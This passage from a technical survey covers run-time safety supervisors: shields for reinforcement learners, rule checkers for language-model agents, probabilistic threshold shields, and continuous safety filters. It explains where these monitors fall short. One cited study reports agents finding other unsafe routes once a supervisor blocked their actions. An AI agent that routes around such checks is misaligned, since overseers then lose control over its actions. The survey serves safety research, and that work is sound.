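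In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) object that building a shield from a game takes computation exponential in the dimensions of the state and action spaces, which severely limits its use. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the amount of computation depends only on the formula and the coarse model, and that the model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. I think both are right, but about different systems. The tank's shield can ignore the heater, but a shield that keeps twenty robots from colliding must track the positions of all of them.

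Building a separate small shield for each rule can leave the controller with no permitted action. Suppose one shield enforces only the tank's level limits and another only the valve rule. At 96 litres with the valve closed, both permit opening it, since the level can reach at most 98 after one second. If it does, the first shield requires the valve to close and the second requires it to stay open. A shield computed from the full game avoids this conflict by forbidding the valve to open at 96 litres. Schneider's monitors can be combined to enforce all their rules, because halting satisfies every rule at once.

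Dividing the space instead of the rules can leave a robot stuck at the border between two regions. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes this problem in earlier work, where each shield monitored one region shared by several robots and had no information about whether the next region was clear. The paper's own method recomputes shields during the run, covering only the states that each robot can reach in the next k steps. Shields merge when robots come close and split when they separate, so if all the robots gather in one place, the method uses a single large shield again. The model of the environment is learned from experience, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

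### Rules checked one step at a time

Many supervisors check each action against a list of rules, which avoids the computation needed to solve a game. This has become common for *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model chooses which software tools to use or how a robot moves. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before the agent transfers money, the supervisor checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action instead, or have the language model reconsider.

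Wang and colleagues tested such rules on a simulated household robot with dangerous instructions in ten categories. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category, and with them it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%, and the checks took milliseconds. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result shows that the language can express those risks, but it is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody had listed. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the examples caught 87% of risky programs in a test with a coding agent.

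One instruction was to fill a mug with water and pour the water onto a laptop. The supervisor let the robot find the mug, fill it, pick it up and find the laptop, and stopped the robot only when it was about to pour. Waiting until the last step did no harm, because a robot that holds a full mug can always refrain from pouring.

Other tasks lack such a safe way to stop. A checker that looks only at the next second would let the tank's valve open at 96 litres, after which both settings would break a rule or risk doing so. Software agents can face the same problem. Suppose an agent has $500 to book a trip, must not exceed that budget and must not leave the traveller without a hotel. A non-refundable flight for $450 breaks neither rule, but if the cheapest hotel costs $80, the agent can no longer finish booking the trip without breaking one. A game-solved shield whose model included the hotel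 prices would have blocked the flight.

Remembering past actions is not enough to avoid this. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls, and reports that agents followed the rules in every test. Such a rule can require an identity check before a refund. But checking each new call against past calls does not by itself show that the agent can continue without breaking a rule. *CaMeLoT* (2026) instead checks the agent's whole plan against temporal properties before the first action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, 2025) estimates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls too low.

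*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) supervises language-model agents by translating a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel, into temporal logic and then into a game between the agent and its environment. The system blocks tool calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. In one example, the agent must check the distance before any booking and may not book a flight for a journey under 500 kilometres.

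The system also blocks the call that ends the task while a requested booking is missing. This turns "eventually make the booking" into "do not finish before making the booking", which is a safety property, so blocking can enforce it. The agent could still put off the booking forever, so the system also suggests calls that would bring the agent closer to finishing. In tests across eight domains, small open models with this shield followed the manuals more closely than larger commercial models without it.

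The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the translation, which language models carry out. Anand and colleagues say their automatic tests give some evidence, but no proof, that the formulas match the manual. Another language model turns tool outputs into the propositions that the shield uses. The game covers only which tools the agent calls, while a separate program checks details such as the ticket class at each call. The game could therefore miss the trap with the expensive flight unless someone wrote the relevant prices into the formula.

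Most supervisors for language-model agents look less far ahead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of run-time monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a supervisor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that nobody has yet replicated this result.

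## Supervisors that allow a small probability of harm

Suppose the tank's valve has a one-in-a-million chance of sticking open each time it opens. An absolute shield, the kind computed from a game, must rule out every violation possible in the model. It can never let the valve open, because a stuck valve could make the tank overflow, but it also cannot keep the valve closed for ever, because the tank could run dry. The winning region is empty, so no absolute shield exists.

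Even where perfectly safe actions exist, there may be very few. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tests an absolute shield on a simulated corridor, a grid of 15 cells with slippery patches and a pit. A controller trained only for reward fell into the pit in 12.5% of runs. The shield prevented every fall but allowed only 2% of the controller's actions. If the designer would have accepted falls in up to 20% of runs, the controller already met the requirement without the shield, which blocked nearly all of its actions.

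### Threshold shields

Jansen and colleagues relax the absolute shield by calculating how risky each action is. The risk of an action is the probability of breaking the rule if the controller takes that action now and the safest available action at every later step. A model checker computes this number from an MDP of the environment. The shield permits action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in s.

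The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.5 permits routes with up to twice the smallest risk, so if a robot has three routes with risks of 1%, 1.5% and 4%, it may take either of the first two. A δ of 1 permits only the safest route, and a δ of 0 permits all three.

A fixed limit can block every action. A limit of 0.5%, for example, would block all three routes and leave the robot with nothing to do. The relative rule avoids this by comparing each action with the safest one, so it always permits at least that action. But if some action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that carries any risk, which makes the shield as strict as an absolute one. This happened throughout Heck and colleagues' tests, so they also tried an additive version, which uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio.

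The risk also depends on how many future steps the calculation covers. If the tank runs forever, its valve will eventually stick, so every action has a risk of 1 and the shield cannot rank them by risk. Jansen and colleagues therefore count only violations within the next ten steps. They add that errors in the model accumulate over longer periods.

They tested the shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They first estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. The shield's model left out the dots, which affect the score but not safety, and this reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². In a small maze with one ghost, the learner won 84% of its 300 training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it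 never won either way, though its scores were higher with the shield. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

### Computing risk during the run

The shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute because the program had to analyse every situation in advance. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that does the analysis while the controller is running, and only for situations the controller is about to reach.

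Their test case is a two-player version of *Snake*, in which two snakes crawl through corridors and try to eat apples without colliding. A snake can choose a direction only at a crossing. While the learner's snake is still in a corridor, a program does the following:

1. It builds a small MDP of everything that could happen before the snake reaches the next crossing and for a set number of steps afterwards, called the horizon.
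2. It computes the risk of each exit from that crossing.
3. It repeats the calculation if the other snake makes a turn in the meantime, since the turn removes some of the uncertainty.
4. When the snake arrives, it blocks the exits that fail the same δ test.

For horizons of up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. The time grows exponentially with the horizon and averaged more than ten seconds near 30 steps. That is too slow for *Snake*, but may be fast enough for factory robots whose tasks take minutes. With a horizon of 15, the shielded learner never lost a game through a collision. After training, it won about 96% of games, compared with 54% for a learner without a shield.

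### Why small risks add up

Both of these shields rate an action on the assumption that the controller will act as safely as possible afterwards, but neither makes it do so. Suppose a robot can choose at each step between a dry path with no risk and a wet shortcut on which it has a 0.001 probability of falling. A shield with a fixed threshold of 0.001 permits the shortcut, because taking it once and then keeping to the dry path has a total risk of 0.001. The shield permits it again at the next step for the same reason. If the controller takes the shortcut 1,000 times, the robot's total probability of falling is about 63%. Risks compound in the same way under any probabilistic constraint that applies only to single steps.

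Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. They mention a stricter alternative, which rates each action by the worst behaviour that could follow it. A threshold on this rating limits the total risk, but it can block every action in some states.

Another remedy is to divide the allowed risk among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step its own risk budget and proves that the total risk is at most ε if the budgets add up to at most ε. For example, if the robot may have at most a 1% chance of a fall over 1,000 steps, an equal division gives each step a budget of 0.00001. The shortcut has a risk of 0.001, a hundred times that budget, so the robot could never use it, even though using it up to ten times would keep the total risk within 1%.

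A shield that allows only a few risks has to keep a record of those the controller has already taken. A three-step example from Heck and colleagues, recast here with a robot, shows this. The robot crosses three stretches of floor. On each of the first two, it can take a safe route or a route with a 10% chance of falling. On the third, it has no choice and falls with probability 10%. Its total risk of falling is 10% if it takes neither optional risk, 19% if it takes one, and 27.1% if it takes both.

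If the limit is 20%, the robot may take the second risk only if it did not take the first. The correct decision on the second stretch therefore depends on the past, as it did for the tank's valve rule. A threshold shield bases its decision only on the current state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a shield and notes that, because the shield ignores accumulated risk, the controller can reach states where the guarantee fails or no action is allowed.

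### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory alone does not solve the problem. In Heck and colleagues' framework, a shield has two inputs: the history of the current run and the choice that the controller proposes next. The choice may be a single action or a probability for each action. The shield either passes the choice on or replaces it. The designer sets a limit ν on the probability that a run ever reaches a harmful state, and would like two guarantees:

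- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the controller has, the policy that results from the shield's corrections keeps the probability of harm at or below ν.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy already keeps the probability of harm at or below ν by itself, the shield never changes any of its choices.

The absolute shield has both properties when ν = 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both.

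Their example has five states: a start, a left room, a right room, a harmless end and a harmful end. From the start, the system moves to the left or right room with probability 1/2 each, whatever the controller does. In each room, the controller can act carefully, which leads to the harmless end, or take a risky action, which always leads to the harmful end. The limit on the probability of harm is 0.5.

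| Choice in the left room | Choice in the right room | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0 | Yes |
| Risky | Careful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Careful | Risky | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 1 | No |

Suppose some shield has both guarantees.

1. Consider the policy in the second row, which is risky only on the left. It meets the limit, so strong permissiveness requires the shield to let its risky action through in the left room.
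2. The policy in the third row, risky only on the right, also meets the limit. The shield must let its risky action through in the right room.
3. Now give the shield the policy in the last row. If the run goes left, the history and the proposed action are the same as in step 1. The shield's inputs are the same, so its output must be too, and it lets the risky action through.
4. If the run goes right, the inputs are the same as in step 2, and the shield again lets the risky action through.
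5. The shield therefore changes nothing, and the policy causes harm with probability 1. This exceeds 0.5, which contradicts strong safety.

Adding a random first step extends the proof to other limits. For a limit of 1%, the first step ends the run in harm with probability 0.5%, leads to the start of the five-state example with probability 1%, and otherwise ends the run harmlessly. Being risky in one room then makes the total probability of harm exactly 1%, and being risky in both makes it 1.5%.

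Enforcing the limit is difficult because it applies to all possible runs taken together, while the shield receives inputs from only one. Whether the risky action is acceptable in the left room depends on what the controller would have done in the right room. With a limit of 0, the other room doesn't matter, because a risky action in either room breaks the limit.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

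No shield can have both guarantees, so Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep one and weaken the other. Two of these shields differ in how they treat runs that did not happen.

The *optimistic shield* counts those runs as if the controller had behaved as safely as possible in them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the controller has taken. For each choice, it adds the amount by which the choice raised the minimum risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. It allows a choice if the total does not exceed ν minus the smallest risk achievable from the start.

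With the three stretches of floor and a limit of 20%, the smallest achievable risk is 10%, so optional risks can add at most 10 percentage points. The first optional risk adds 9 points, so the shield allows it. The second would add 8.1 more, since the robot gets that far with probability 0.9. That would bring the added risk to 17.1 points, which is over the 10 allowed, so the shield blocks it.

In the five-state example, the optimistic shield fails. The risky action uses 0.5 in either room, which is exactly the amount available, so the shield allows it in both. The shield has strong permissiveness but only *weak safety*, meaning that the choices in any one run are consistent with some policy that meets the limit.

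The *pessimistic shield* starts from the highest possible total risk, assuming the worst about the other runs, and allows a risky choice only after the controller has made enough safe ones to bring the total below the limit. On the three stretches of floor, the highest risk is 27.1%, so the controller must first lower it by 7.1 points. The shield blocks the first optional risk, which lowers the total by 8.1 points to 19%, and then allows the second. Taking only the first risk would also have given a total of 19%, but this shield does not allow it.

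In the five-state example, the pessimistic shield blocks the risky action in both rooms. It has strong safety but only *weak permissiveness*, which means it interferes only while the controller's choices so far could have come from a policy that breaks the limit.

A *saturated shield* is strongly safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. For the five states, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Other shields divide the allowance, for example by letting the controller take the risky action with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Each shield is safe because it fixes the division in advance, but each also blocks some policies that would have met the limit.

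Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Their program approaches one step by step. It starts with the absolute shield and goes through a log of choices that the controller has made or proposed. For each choice, it calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice, and it adds the permission if that risk is within the limit. The order matters because a permission granted early can use up some of the allowed risk that would have been more useful later.

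The program can also collect the log while the controller is in use, as long as it adds new permissions only between runs. If it added them during a run, the guarantee could fail. In the five-state example, a run that went left would get permission for the risky action on the left, and a run that went right would get permission for the one on the right. Every run would end in harm, even though each permission would be acceptable by itself.

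### Tests of the new shields

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on the corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks, the larger of which has about 87,000 states. The table shows the results for controllers trained only for reward, with a limit of 20% on the probability of harm. Each shield's entry gives the share of the controller's actions that the shield allowed, followed by the probability of harm.

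| Shield | Corridor | Power management | Smaller drone task | Larger drone task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, harm 12.5% | 100%, harm 47.9% | 100%, harm 24.0% | 100%, harm 91.2% |
| Absolute | 2.0%, harm 0% | 77.1%, harm 0% | 20.7%, harm 0% | 16.0%, harm 0% |
| Additive threshold | 73.5%, harm 12.5% | 100%, harm 47.9% | 100%, harm 24.0% | 91.5%, harm 13.9% |
| Updated between runs | 93.6%, harm 12.5% | 87.0%, harm 6.2% | 53.8%, harm 16.0% | 73.3%, harm 19.7% |
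| Built from a log | 96.8%, harm 12.5% | 90.8%, harm 9.7% | 65.6%, harm 20.0% | 74.3%, harm 20.0% |

The threshold shield broke the limit in two of the four tasks, where it blocked nothing. In the larger drone task, it met the limit and allowed more than the safe shields did, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The two shields at the bottom of the table always met the limit and allowed far more than the absolute shield, especially in the corridor. The pessimistic shield was also too cautious in these tests, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive threshold.

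The gains depend on the limit and on the controller. With a limit of 5%, the new shields allowed no more actions in the corridor than the absolute shield did. In the smaller drone task, they gave no gain for a controller that chose its actions at random, since all three shields allowed about 72% of those actions. This is probably because a permission applies only to the exact history for which the program granted it, and a random controller seldom repeats a history.

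Heck and colleagues also built shields whose permissions depend only on the current state. These shields need less data. They allowed slightly more in the power-management task, 92.4%, but only 23.9% in the smaller drone task.

The new shields answered at least 700 queries a second and used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most tasks, the shield built from a log was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps.

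### Declaring the risk allowance in advance

Two papers seem to contradict the impossibility proof. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that guarantees a limit on the total probability of harm and still lets the learner find the best policy within that limit. A follow-up, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), also covers uncertain transition probabilities and describes its shields as "sound and optimal".

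The 2025 method adds a number q to the state. This *safety level* is the highest probability of harm that the controller may still incur from that point on. It starts at the overall limit p. At each step, the controller chooses an action and also declares a new safety level for every state that could come next. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

- The average of the declared levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
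- No declared level is lower than the smallest probability of harm achievable from that state. For a harmful state, this is 1.

These conditions are enough to prove that the probability of harm is at most p. The first condition keeps the average level over all possible runs from ever rising above p, and the second gives every run that has reached harm a level of 1. The share of runs that have reached harm therefore cannot exceed the average level. As with an absolute shield, the argument does not depend on how the controller makes its choices, so it also holds during training.

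In the five-state example, q starts at 0.5. The controller must declare its levels for both rooms before the random step determines which one it enters.

| Level for the left room | Level for the right room | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | May be risky on the left only |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | May be risky on the right only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | May be risky with probability up to 1/2 in either room |
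| 1 | 1 | 1 | Shield rejects the declaration |

The method avoids the contradiction because the controller's declared safety levels give the shield the missing information about the runs that will not happen. Heck and colleagues' proof relies on the shield having the same inputs in the left room for two policies, one that is risky only there and one that is risky in both rooms. With safety levels, the inputs differ. The first policy can declare levels of 1 and 0, but the second would need a level of 1 in both rooms, which the shield rejects at the start.

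"Optimal" can also mean something weaker than strong permissiveness. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a shield optimal if, for every policy that meets the limit, the shield accepts some policy with at least the same expected return, or nearly the same for approximate versions. The shield need not accept the original policy. For example, a controller that is risky only in the left room meets the limit, but the shield will block its risky action if the controller declares levels of 0 for the left room and 1 for the right.

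Every policy that meets the limit has a suitable declaration. For each possible next state, the controller can declare the policy's true probability of causing harm from that state. The weighted average of these numbers is the policy's current probability of harm, and none of them can be below the achievable minimum, so both conditions hold. In practice, the shield uses an upper estimate of that minimum, so some of the optimality results are approximate.

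The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the controller. Heck and colleagues' impossibility result applies to a shield that works with any controller and takes only the controller's past and proposed choices as input. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require more from the controller. A saturated shield also divides the allowance in advance, but the designer or the order of the log determines the division. With safety levels, the learner chooses the division and can use the allowance where it earns the most reward.

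The shield requires the controller to have an extra output for its declarations, so an existing controller without one cannot use the shield directly. Someone could calculate suitable declarations from that controller's policy and the model, but this requires access to the whole policy, which ordinary shields do not need. The learner also has a larger problem to solve because it must choose a level for every possible next state.

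Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on a video-streaming problem, four grid worlds and a version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost and more than 100,000 states. The limits on the probability of harm ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and testing. It also earned more reward in every case than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which learned to meet the constraint but did poorly at the tasks. In the two grid worlds with a bridge over lava, the shielded learner took much longer to train than an unconstrained one, which headed straight for the goal.

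The method needs exact probabilities for every transition that affects safety. *ProSh* (2025) also includes a risk budget in the state but works without a model during learning. It constrains expected cost, and its guarantees are only approximate.

### Threshold shields in MiniGridSafe

Threshold shields remain easier to use than any of these, because they work with ordinary controllers and need only a table of risks. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides TempestPy, a software library that computes such tables and connects them to standard training programs. The paper also provides MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model automatically, so the model matches the simulator exactly.

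The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a fixed threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones, so the controller always has at least one action available.

In one experiment, the controller had to cross a slippery cliff above lava. On the slippery tiles, it slid north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the slope. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained controllers with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, five times each. With either threshold, the shield kept the controller some distance from the lava. The shielded controllers earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. The unshielded controller eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

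A few falls are expected, since both thresholds permit some risk. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the threshold, which is true of each action's calculated risk when some action meets the threshold. But the shield does not track the risks of earlier actions, so a threshold of 0.01 does not guarantee that at most 1% of runs end in the lava.

The second experiment used a threshold of 0. The controller had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent, and in the shield's model, the opponent made the worst possible moves. With the shield, the controller quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. Without it, the controller's reward stayed low and the opponent kept catching it. Here the guarantee does cover whole runs, because the risk is zero at every step and so the total is also zero.

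## Safety filters for continuous control

The shields described so far choose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve. A car's braking force can take any value within a range, and the car's position and speed also vary continuously, so no program can list every combination. A *safety filter* is a supervisor for such systems. It changes an action only when safety requires it, and usually substitutes the closest safe one. Krasowski and colleagues call this substitution action projection. If the filter runs during training, the substitution also affects what the controller learns.

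Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and driving straight at it at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most b = 8 m/s², and its learned controller outputs a command to coast. The safety rule is that the distance must never fall below zero. The designer measures this distance to a line just in front of the wall, so a car that stops on the line has not hit the wall.

A car at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop under full braking. Here that is 400/16 = 25 metres, which leaves 5 metres to spare. Coasting uses up those 5 metres in a quarter of a second, and after that no action can prevent the crash. Engineers mainly use three methods to work out when and how much to change such a proposal.

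### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest set of states from which a machine can stay safe despite the worst possible disturbance. It needs a model of how the state changes, limits on the actions and disturbances, and a function l(x) that is positive in permitted states and zero or negative in forbidden ones. For the car, l is the distance to the line.

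A program uses these inputs to compute a *value function* V(x), the lowest value l will reach if the controller always acts as well as possible and the disturbance always does the most harm. The car's best action is to brake fully, which stops it 5 metres from the line, so V = 5. If a downhill slope could cancel up to 1 m/s² of braking, the car might need 400/14 = 28.6 metres to stop, and V would be 1.4.

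The standard method stores V on a grid of states and works backwards in time:

1. Set V equal to l at every grid point.
2. At each point, find the action that makes V highest a moment later, assuming the disturbance that makes it lowest.
3. Replace V at that point by the result if it is lower than the present value.
4. Repeat until the calculation covers the chosen time horizon.

Step 2 uses the quantity

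H = max over actions u of the min over disturbances d of ∇V · f(x, u, d),

where f(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes. The product ∇V · f is therefore the rate at which V changes. As the time steps shrink, the procedure becomes a partial differential equation named after Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs.

The states where V ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that no controller can guarantee safety from inside the tube, but some controller can keep the system safe from any state outside it, whatever the disturbance. The states outside the tube are therefore the largest set from which any filter that relies on the same model can guarantee safety.

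The guarantee holds only up to the calculation's time horizon. A car 20 metres from the line at 20 metres per second cannot stop in time, but with full braking it takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the line. A calculation with a one-second horizon would therefore classify this state as safe.

A filter could always apply the action that keeps V highest, but the car would then brake fully no matter how far away the wall was. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that designers usually avoid such overcaution with a *least restrictive* filter, which acts only near the edge of the tube. This filter would let the car coast for a quarter of a second and then brake fully.

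Borquez and colleagues point out that this sudden switching makes real machines jerk back and forth. They use V to find every action that is safe in a given state. A designer can then build smoother filters that pick the safe action closest to the proposed one. They tested their filters in simulations of rocket landings and blimp flights, and on a wheeled robot.

### What the grid costs

The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the game used to compute a shield. With 31 points per variable, the car's distance and speed need 961 grid points, but a drone model with 12 variables would need about 8 × 10¹⁷. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of grid solvers below five dimensions.

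Engineers have usually computed the safe set in advance, which takes minutes to hours, and had the machine look it up. The stored result goes out of date if the wind or the obstacles change. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to recompute the safe set while the machine moves. On one workstation processor, it solves a three-dimensional pursuit problem 112 times a second and a four-dimensional one 61 times a second. On a small computer built for robots, it solves the three-dimensional problem 66 times a second on a coarser grid.

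The solver reaches these speeds with 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, which verification studies normally use, it takes 21 to 33 times as long. Its 64-bit result for the three-dimensional problem matches an earlier published one to within 0.04% of the number of grid cells.

Computation time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The four-dimensional problem, with 31 points per variable, takes 16 milliseconds. With the same number of points per variable and the same speed per point, a six-dimensional problem would take about 15 seconds, which is too slow to keep the car from hitting the wall.

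### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(x) is a formula that marks the safe states as those where h ≥ 0 and also limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set. For the car, a suitable function is the spare distance:

h = distance − v²/(2b).

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require every action to satisfy

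dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The more room the system has, the faster h may fall. At the edge, where h = 0, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h cannot drop below zero.

With α(h) = h, the filter handles the car's proposal as follows:

1. The present value of h is 30 − 25 = 5, so dh/dt must be at least −5.
2. The distance shrinks at rate v. If the car's acceleration is a, which is negative during braking, then v²/(2b) changes at rate va/b. Therefore dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b).
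3. Coasting means a = 0, which gives dh/dt = −20. This breaks the condition.
4. The condition −20(1 + a/8) ≥ −5 holds when a ≤ −6.

The filter brakes at 6 m/s², the permitted action closest to coasting. If the controller keeps proposing to coast, the filter repeats the calculation continuously and h decays as 5e⁻ᵗ. The braking rises to about 7 m/s² and then eases off. After three seconds, the car is about 25 centimetres from the line and moving at about 0.3 metres per second, and it keeps getting closer without ever crossing the line.

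The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = kh, the filter requires braking of at least 8 − 2k in the present state. Earlier methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which corresponds to k = 0, so the car would have to brake fully with 5 metres to spare. With k = 4, the car may coast for now.

A larger k requires more frequent checks. If the filter used k = 4 but checked only once a second, it would allow the car to coast for a full second. The car would then be 10 metres from the line and need 25 metres to stop. The proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant, so a filter that runs at intervals needs either very short intervals or an extra margin.

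For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the action. Finding the closest permitted action is then a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues mention related controllers that solved such programs 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on model cars.

The main example is cruise control that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The quadratic program treats this gap as a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed as a soft one. In a simulation, the car starts 150 metres behind a slower vehicle, speeds up towards 22 metres per second while it has room, and then settles at the other vehicle's speed.

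### A formula stricter than the rule

The rule for the car is "distance ≥ 0". The barrier condition h ≥ 0 is also an explicit constraint, since it is a formula, but it is stricter than the rule, for the same reason as the set W in the cliff example. A car 20 metres from the line and travelling at 20 metres per second obeys the rule but violates the barrier condition, because h = −5.

The extra term v²/(2b) comes from the car's dynamics, not from what the designer wants. The same rule gives a different barrier for a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², because it needs 50 metres to stop from that speed. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) gives the example of rain weakening the brakes, which makes the barrier wrong. The extra term would vanish, and h would equal the distance, only if braking were unlimited.

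A useful barrier h has to include the speed as well as the distance here, because the distance changes at a rate of −v, which the brakes cannot alter instantly. With h = distance and α(h) = h, the condition is v ≤ distance. At 20 metres per second, every action satisfies this condition 30 metres from the line, and no action satisfies it 19 metres from the line.

Ames and colleagues met a similar problem in their cruise control. Their first barrier used only the gap and the speed. It kept the gap but required braking and acceleration outside the usual comfort limits. They then derived a barrier that accounts for the limits on wheel force. For lane keeping, they used a formula of the same form as the car's. It is the distance to the edge of the permitted strip minus the squared sideways speed divided by twice the maximum sideways acceleration.

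The main difficulty with this method is finding the barrier function h. Ames and colleagues proved that one exists for any closed, bounded set that the system never leaves, provided that a smooth function describes the set. However, their proof assumes that such a set is already known and does not show how to find one. In 2016, they wrote that how to design barriers for machines with limited actions and delayed effects, like the car's brakes, was an open question.

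When nobody can derive a machine's barrier function h by hand, a program can compute the reachability value function V and use it as the barrier. For the car, V and h are the same function. But computing V on a grid again requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and V may have sharp corners where its rate of change is undefined.

### Predictive safety filters

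A *predictive safety filter*, as mentioned earlier, searches for an escape route at each step instead of using a formula for the whole safe set. The plan has to start as close as possible to the proposed action and end somewhere known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, describe the basic version. Its inputs are a model, the limits on states and actions, a number of steps N, and a *terminal set*, a control-invariant set with a known controller that keeps the system inside it. The filter solves this problem:

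choose u₀, …, u_{N−1} to minimise ‖u₀ − proposed action‖

subject to three conditions: the model predicts the states, every state and action stays within its limits, and the last state is in the terminal set. The filter applies only u₀ and solves a new problem at the next step.

For the car, the terminal set can consist of standing still at or before the line. Suppose each step lasts half a second, the acceleration is constant during a step, and N = 6. If the car coasts for one step, it is 20 metres from the line and cannot stop. The closest workable first action is braking at 4 m/s², with this plan:

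- Brake at 4 m/s² for half a second, which slows the car from 20 to 18 metres per second and takes 9.5 metres.
- Brake at 8 m/s² for two seconds, which slows it to 2 metres per second and takes 20 metres.
- Brake at 4 m/s² for the last half second, which stops it after another 0.5 metres.

The distances add up to exactly 30 metres. The rest of the plan also serves as the backup. At the next step, the filter can drop the action it just used and add one at the end that keeps the car stationary. This gives another valid plan of the same length, so if the filter finds a plan at the start, it will always have one. If the search for a better plan takes too long, the car can carry out the next action of the old one.

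All three methods prevent the crash when the controller keeps proposing to coast, but they drive the car differently:

| Filter | First response | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive reachability filter | Lets the car coast for 0.25 seconds | Full braking until the car stops on the line |
| Barrier function with α(h) = h | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Braking rises to about 7 m/s², then eases off as the car creeps towards the line |
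| Predictive filter with half-second steps | Brakes at 4 m/s² for 0.5 seconds | Full braking for 2 seconds, then 4 m/s² until the car stops on the line |

The terminal set can be small because the filter only needs a plan that reaches it from the current state. Here the set contains only stationary cars, yet the filter allows a car to travel at 20 metres per second. If the horizon is too short, the filter can't find plans from some safe states. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds, so with N = 4, a horizon of two seconds, the filter would find no plan from the car's present state, even though that state is safe.

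The search has to run while the machine moves. For most machines, it is a difficult optimisation problem with many local solutions, and Knoedler and colleagues say that its solution time typically grows with the cube of the horizon. A barrier filter solves a much simpler problem at each step, but someone has to find the barrier first.

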